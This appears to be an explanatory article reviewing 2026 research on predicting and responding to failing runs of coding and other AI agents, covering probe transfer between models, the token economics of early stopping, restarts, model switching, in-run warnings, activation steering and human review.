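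*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to transfer a probe between models. The monitor represents each activation vector by its similarities to the vectors that the same model computes for a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Suppose model A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text as (0.8, 0.6). Model B has the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the anchors as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the text as (−0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0) on the raw activations gives the text a score of 0.8 in model A and −0.6 in model B. But the text's dot products with the two anchors are 0.8 and 0.6 in both models, so a probe fitted to these similarities would give the same score in both.

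The geometry of one real model is not an exact rotation of another's, so how well a probe transfers depends on how similar the two are. One of the paper's experiments, on updates to a model, uses 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. A probe for whether a program passes its tests after 40 steps of work is much harder to transfer than one for whether a prompt is safe.

Anyone who tries this with coding agents will also have to rule out task difficulty as an explanation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the success rates of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B correlate at 0.863 across the 500 Verified tasks. A probe that had learned only which tasks are hard for one model would therefore predict the other's failures quite well in a pooled comparison. The LiveClawBench results also suggest that there may be less to detect early in a run if the new model is stronger.

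Updates to the same model are a milder change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted safety probes to several open-weight models and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, mostly preserved the probes' performance. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them unreliable, though the effect varied a lot by target. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model would refuse a request remained fairly reliable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

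Duan recommends retesting every probe after fine-tuning and, as a first repair, realigning it with the new activations, which requires no new labels. Duan's probes were not coding probes, but the advice probably applies to those too. For a coding agent, retesting takes more work than realigning because it requires new runs with graded outcomes from the updated model.

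## Acting on an alarm

An alarm means only that a run will probably fail, and the right response depends on the cause. Shi and Assunção distinguish three causes: the issue may be too hard for most models, the model may be too weak, or the model may be able to solve the issue but have gone wrong in this attempt, which they call a bad run.

| Action | What it can repair | What a false alarm costs |
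|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | nothing, but it saves tokens | a success |
| Restart the same model | a bad run | a success, if the new attempt fails |
| Switch to a stronger model | a model that is too weak | the price of the stronger model |
| Steer the activations | a bad habit, such as endless rechecking | some disturbance to a good run |
| Call a person | an unclear issue, or one beyond the model | the person's time |

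None of these helps if the task's tests reject correct patches. If an agent has a patch but never submits it, the only fix needed is for the scaffold to submit it.

### What stopping costs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 400 would fail, and a monitor with 30% recall and a 5% false-positive rate stops every run it flags. It stops 0.30 × 400 = 120 runs that would have failed and 0.05 × 600 = 30 that would have succeeded, so 80% of its alarms are correct.

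Suppose also that a complete run uses 40,000 tokens on average and that each stopped run would have used another 20,000. The monitor then saves 150 × 20,000 = 3 million tokens and loses 30 successes, so it saves 100,000 tokens per lost success. Without the monitor, the agent uses 40 million tokens to solve 600 tasks, or about 66,700 per solved task. Stopping is worthwhile on this measure because it saves more tokens per lost success than the agent uses per solved task without the monitor.

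| Tokens left in each stopped run | Tokens saved per lost success | Change in tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | +1.3% |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | −2.6% |
| 30,000 | 150,000 | −6.6% |

Monitoring uses the same number of tokens per solved task as not monitoring if stopped runs would otherwise have used about 13,300 more tokens, a third of an average run. If the alarm comes later, each solved task takes more tokens, even if the alarm is just as accurate.

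The failure rate matters as much as the timing. If a stronger agent fails only 100 of the 1,000 tasks, the same monitor stops 30 failing runs and 45 successful ones. With 20,000 tokens left in each run, it saves about 33,300 tokens per lost success, which is less than the 44,400 now needed to produce one. The monitor would therefore waste tokens with this agent, even though the same recall and false-positive rate helped the weaker one.

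Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general condition, including the cost of the monitor. Let g be the share of the agents' total cost that stopping avoids, m the monitor's cost as a share of the same total, and r the false-positive rate. The cost per solved task falls only if

g > m + r.

In the first example, g is 3/40 = 7.5% and r is 5%, so the monitor may cost at most 2.5% of what the agents cost. A linear probe costs almost nothing to run, but a language model that reads the record can easily exceed that limit. When Liang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to judge runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures better than any other monitor they tried. It saved 16.0% of the agents' cost, but its checks added 44.9%, so each solved task became about a third more expensive.

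Their own monitor averages the scores of five small language models. Each model reads the agent's last three actions and their results at step 5 and every three steps after that. They tested the monitor on saved runs, counting the cost of every check it would have made.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
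| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The third row looks good only if cost per solved task is all that matters. The monitor lost 40 of 144 successes (28%), although Liang and colleagues had set its threshold to lose about 5% on earlier tasks. A company that needs those issues fixed would probably rather pay for the runs. A monitor can also lower the cost per solved task just by stopping runs on expensive tasks. Because each agent tried each task only once, we can't tell from this test whether the monitor detected bad runs or hard tasks.

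The saving on Verified depends on very few runs. The monitor correctly stopped only eight Luna runs on that benchmark, and three of them account for 65.8% of the cost that correct stops avoided.

### A cascade of probes

An operator may want to set a limit on successes lost to early stopping, then save as much compute as possible within it. Ruan and colleagues built a monitor that does this with linear probes. It checks a run after each of the first six rounds, using a separate probe and threshold for each round, and stops the run as soon as a score exceeds its threshold.

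1. They fit the probes so that every run gets its scores from probes that had no runs of the same task in their training data.
2. For each check, they set a minimum share of successful runs that must pass it, such as 95%. They then use a fifth of the tasks to find the strictest threshold that meets this minimum with 95% confidence.
3. They try six possible minimums at each of the six checks, or 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations, and simulate each one on another fifth of the tasks.
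4. They discard combinations that lose too many successes over the whole run, with a safety margin of two percentage points, and keep the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the monitor stops nothing.
5. They measure the result on the remaining tasks.

The confidence requirement makes the thresholds conservative. If 97 of 100 successful runs stay below a threshold, the 95% lower bound on the true share is only about 92.4%, so that threshold would satisfy a minimum of 90% but not 95%.

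The search matters because some checks are more informative than others. It can switch off a check where the probe is still near chance and allow more false alarms at a more informative one. Giving all six checks the same minimum saved at most 8.3% of tokens, and usually none.

Ruan and colleagues tested the cascade on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop, rather than on software tasks. These are the average savings in generated tokens for two limits on the false-positive rate of the whole run.

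| Environment | Model | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The cascade beat the best single check in all six rows, by a factor of 1.5 to 8.8 at the 10% limit. The results vary considerably with how the tasks are divided; the 41.5%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 15.8 points over 20 repetitions. In ALFWorld, where the probes' signal was weak, the cascade stopped few runs and so preserved the successes.

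An operator who wants a guarantee can freeze the thresholds and check them once on new runs. By the same calculation as Gao's, guaranteeing that at least 98% of successful runs survive takes about 149 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% takes about 299. The check needs more runs if the monitor loses any of them.

Savings will probably be smaller on coding tasks, for two reasons. The cascade makes all its decisions in the first six rounds, when probes on coding agents can hardly distinguish between attempts at the same task. Some of the savings may also come from recognising hard tasks, and an operator could save even more by not starting those.

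### A text monitor on SWE-bench Verified

The closest comparison on coding tasks, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), uses no activations. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the patch. They trained it on final outcomes and on the share of target tests that the unfinished patch already passed. They also used pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should help the model learn more than how difficult each task is.

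The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, because its early scores were too noisy. After that, it stops a run only after several high scores. Wang and colleagues trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on 100 other Verified tasks, with five runs per task. The table compares its results at a target false-positive rate of 5% with those of a rule that uses only the number of steps.

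| Agent's model | Recall | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by the step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

These savings easily satisfy the condition g > m + r, since the monitor adds less than 1% to the agent's computation. With Qwen3.6-27B, the computation per solved task falls by about 16%. Recall is almost the same as in the invented example, but the saving is larger because the stopped runs were long and the model processes a longer history at each further step.

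A step counter alone achieves between 56% and 75% of the saving. Much of the remaining signal may come from the issue text. Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, leaving only the issue text and the position in the run, both of which are the same for all attempts at a task that have reached the same step. Recall fell from 30.5% to 22.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 39.8% to 39.0% for a monitor trained on Qwen3.5-9B's own runs. The recent steps therefore improve recall for the stronger model but add almost nothing for the weaker one at this threshold.

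### Choosing tasks instead of stopping runs

If alarms largely identify hard tasks, an operator with a fixed token budget could choose tasks by difficulty instead of by alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two approaches by replaying recorded runs. When a policy picks a task, the simulation draws one of the agent's saved runs of that task at random and subtracts its tokens from the budget. If the run succeeded, the simulation counts the task as solved and removes it. The goal is to solve as many tasks as possible within the budget.

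The main policy for choosing tasks, Thompson sampling, estimates each task's success rate, with a margin of uncertainty. It bases its initial estimates on another model's results and updates them after each run. If the other model solved one task in eight of ten attempts and a second task in one of ten, the initial estimates are 9/12 = 0.75 and 2/12 = 0.17. To choose a task, the policy draws a random value from each task's range of plausible rates, divides it by the task's average cost and picks the task with the highest result. Cheap, easy tasks usually come first, but the random draw means that tasks with uncertain success rates are sometimes chosen too.

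On the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs, Thompson sampling solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy given every task's true success rate solved 173. Thompson sampling used at most 12,300 tokens per solved task, compared with about 37,700 when taking the tasks in turn, so a large part of its lead must come from picking tasks with short runs.

On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, using a monitor of the first five turns to stop runs led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and no more than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

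Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replaced the monitor with artificial ones of known accuracy. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that made most of its errors on hard tasks needed an AUROC of at least 0.90. On the OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor helped only at a budget of 25 million tokens, not at budgets from 2 to 10 million. This is probably because a good policy uses a small budget on easy tasks, where few runs fail and stopping them saves few tokens.

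These numbers depend on information that a new project would not have. The policy used another model's results on the same tasks and each task's average cost in the runs being replayed. Poor information can be worse than none, as on the OpenHands runs, where the policy solved 46 tasks when it started from a different agent's results and 52.5 when it started with no information. No one has tested the policies on live agents, and a developer who needs a particular issue fixed can't switch to an easier one.

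This does not contradict the savings that Wang and colleagues found. Their monitor waits 20 steps instead of deciding at turn five, and they measured tokens saved on a fixed list of tasks without comparing the monitor with a policy that chooses among tasks.

### Restarting the same model

When an operator stops a run after an alarm, the saved tokens can go toward another attempt. Shi and Assunção estimate how much another attempt could help, using repeated runs by two older Llama models. Differences in issue difficulty explain 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs by the same model on the same issue explain 42%. A second attempt might therefore succeed in many cases where the first failed.

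However, the alarm has to find the runs that a retry would likely fix. Shi and Assunção give the example of a model that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones. If both are equally common, 90% of the failures are on hard issues. An alarm that detects only difficulty would flag these failures, where a retry works 10% of the time, and miss the failures on easy issues, where a retry works 90% of the time.

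Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of restart with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of the tasks without intervention. A cold restart keeps nothing from the stopped run. The other kind also begins with an empty conversation, but the agent receives the stopped run's edits as a patch that it can inspect, apply or ignore. At a target false-positive rate of 25%, the monitor stopped 38.8% of all runs. For 1,000 runs, their percentages work out as follows.

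| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 228 | 228 |
| of these, solved on the new attempt | 46 | 66 |
| Successful runs stopped | 160 | 160 |
| of these, failed on the new attempt | 44 | 14 |
| Net gain in solved tasks | 2 | 52 |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

The cold restart repaired only a fifth of the flagged failures, although the model solves two thirds of all tasks. One would expect this if most of the flagged failures were on hard issues. The repairs barely offset the runs that would have succeeded without a restart but failed after one.

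Offering the old edits helped mainly by reducing the damage from false alarms. Of the 50 additional solved tasks, 30 come from successful runs that survived a false alarm and 20 from additional repairs. The method also lets the agent continue after an alarm until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another, so a good run may finish its fix before the restart. When Wang and colleagues cut the runs off immediately, the share of false alarms that ended in failure rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

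The gain of 5.2 percentage points corresponds to 26 of the 500 test runs. These runs cover only 100 tasks, so a few tasks could account for much of the gain. The gains were smaller for Qwen3.5-9B (up to 4.0 points) and Gemma4-31B (3.0 points), but both were larger than with a cold restart.

### Switching to another model

Switching models may help if each model has its own strengths. Among the seven recent models that Shi and Assunção studied, the best solved 76.8% of the Verified tasks, while at least one model solved 86.8%. This ten-point gap could come from different strengths or from luck alone. For example, if model A solves every issue with a probability of 0.7 and model B with 0.6, at least one succeeds 88% of the time, although neither has any special strengths. Two attempts by A do better, at 91%.

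Shi and Assunção simulated models that differ only in overall ability and found gaps about as large as the real one. They then tested whether choosing a model for each issue helps.

| Strategy | Gain over one fixed model |
|---|---|
| Choose by past runs of the same issue (two Llama models) | 0.09 points |
| Choose by the issue text (seven recent models) | 0.41 points |
| Send every failure of the best model to a fixed second model | 6.91 points |

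The first two gains are indistinguishable from zero. The third comes from a second attempt and assumes that the operator knows exactly which runs failed. If a probe flagged 30% of the failures, and those were as repairable as the rest, the third gain would shrink to about two points, before any losses from false alarms.

Some models have lasting advantages on particular issues, but in the repeated Llama runs these appeared on only about 15 of 522 issues. Switching models therefore makes sense when it replaces a cheap model with one that is better overall. Even then it may not help, because 45% of all failures in the seven-model data were on 64 issues that none of the models solved.

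### Warnings that disrupt good runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that warning an agent and letting its run continue can do more damage than the failures the warning is meant to prevent. They trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's record, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, they either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its prompt, up to three times per run.

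On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, every version of this intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 25 to 30 percentage points from 64%. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, its success rate fell by at least 30 points. The same interventions lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA by 2 to 7 points and GLM-4.7's by at most 4. The drops differed mainly because some agents handled the interruption better than others.

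They describe the effect with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of previously successful tasks that now fail. (Here r is not the false-positive rate.) The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 tasks from the household game ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. Intervention should therefore help if p exceeds 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of roughly 4.7 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

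The rates r and d reflect chance as well as the effect of the warning. Even without an intervention, an agent that solves each task 11% of the time would, on a second attempt, fail 89% of the tasks it had solved before. A pilot with 50 tasks and an 11% success rate also yields only about five successes per repetition from which to estimate d. The difference in overall success is safer to rely on than either rate.

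The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate how well the monitor judged individual runs. Vasudev and colleagues calculated it from 1,372 steps on only 21 tasks, without comparing attempts at the same task. But according to their analysis, even a perfect predictor would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because agents often failed to use the correction.

Coding agents show a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviews the agent's steps and adds advice to its prompt. The advice raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified by 4.2 percentage points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2, apparently by distracting it.

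### Steering the activations

If a probe can detect a bad habit in the activations, editing the activations may correct it without adding any text. *TACT* proposes this for two habits of coding agents. An agent is overthinking if it keeps reasoning about information it already has, and overacting if it keeps calling tools without taking in the results or learning anything new. The method labels steps of recorded runs, finds directions in the residual stream for these habits, and adjusts the activations along those directions during a run.

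*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that models resolve fewer issues when they overthink more. Hard issues could cause both overthinking and failure, so this alone does not show that less overthinking would help. In the same paper, generating two solutions with low reasoning effort and keeping the one with less overthinking resolved 27.3% of issues, nearly matching the high-effort setting at 43% lower cost. Choosing between finished attempts also avoids interrupting a good run.

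Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, later rebuilt TACT from its description because its code was not public. They describe two versions. Both measure the activations along each direction as z, the number of standard deviations from normal, and change z only when it falls outside the range −k to k. The "cap" version then moves z back to the nearest limit. The "gate" version moves z toward that limit by λ times the distance between them. If k = 2 and z = 3, the cap gives 2, a gate with λ = 0.5 gives 2.5, and one with λ = 1.5 overshoots the limit and gives 1.5.

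Luan and colleagues also developed a method that chooses the strength of the correction at every turn. It predicts how close to normal each strength would bring the activations, and adjusts those predictions using the outcomes of earlier tasks. They tested all versions on Qwen3.5-27B with mini-swe-agent, steering 10 of the model's 64 layers.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
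| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| TACT, cap | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| TACT, gate | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Adaptive, cap | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Adaptive, gate | 63.0% | 32.6% |

All versions did better than no steering, and these results are more credible because a separate team obtained them. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the cap version's lead there is four tasks. Verified has 500 tasks, each worth 0.2 points, yet all seven results that Luan and colleagues report for it are whole percentages. They may have used only 100 tasks, in which case the fixed cap's lead is seven tasks. They give no confidence intervals for either benchmark.

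Their argument for varying the strength is weaker. They ran five settings of λ on four Verified tasks. No setting solved more than two, while picking the best setting for each task in hindsight would have solved three. Five attempts with the same setting could produce such a gap by luck, just as two attempts by different models can.

Steering is the only one of these actions that changes the same activations a probe reads, and it does not discard the run if the alarm is false. Like a probe, it cannot be used through an ordinary API, and it can only correct the habits it was built for. An agent that calmly fixes the wrong function, for example, may have normal values of z.

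### Calling a person

A person can explain what a vague issue means or decide how the software should behave, which a restart or correction cannot do. Shi and Assunção recommend human help for issues that are too hard for the available models, but none of the alarm studies described here, including theirs, tested it.

The false alarms in the first example would do less harm if a person reviewed each alarm. The monitor would raise 150 alarms in 1,000 runs. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 25 hours, including five hours on the 30 runs that needed no help. Those runs could then resume from where they had paused, so the operator would lose time but no successful runs.

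A hint from the person would often not be enough. Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs often become unrecoverable almost immediately after the decisive error, so the scaffold may have to restore the files and the conversation to an earlier step before the person's answer can help. A scaffold meant to call for help should therefore save both at every step.
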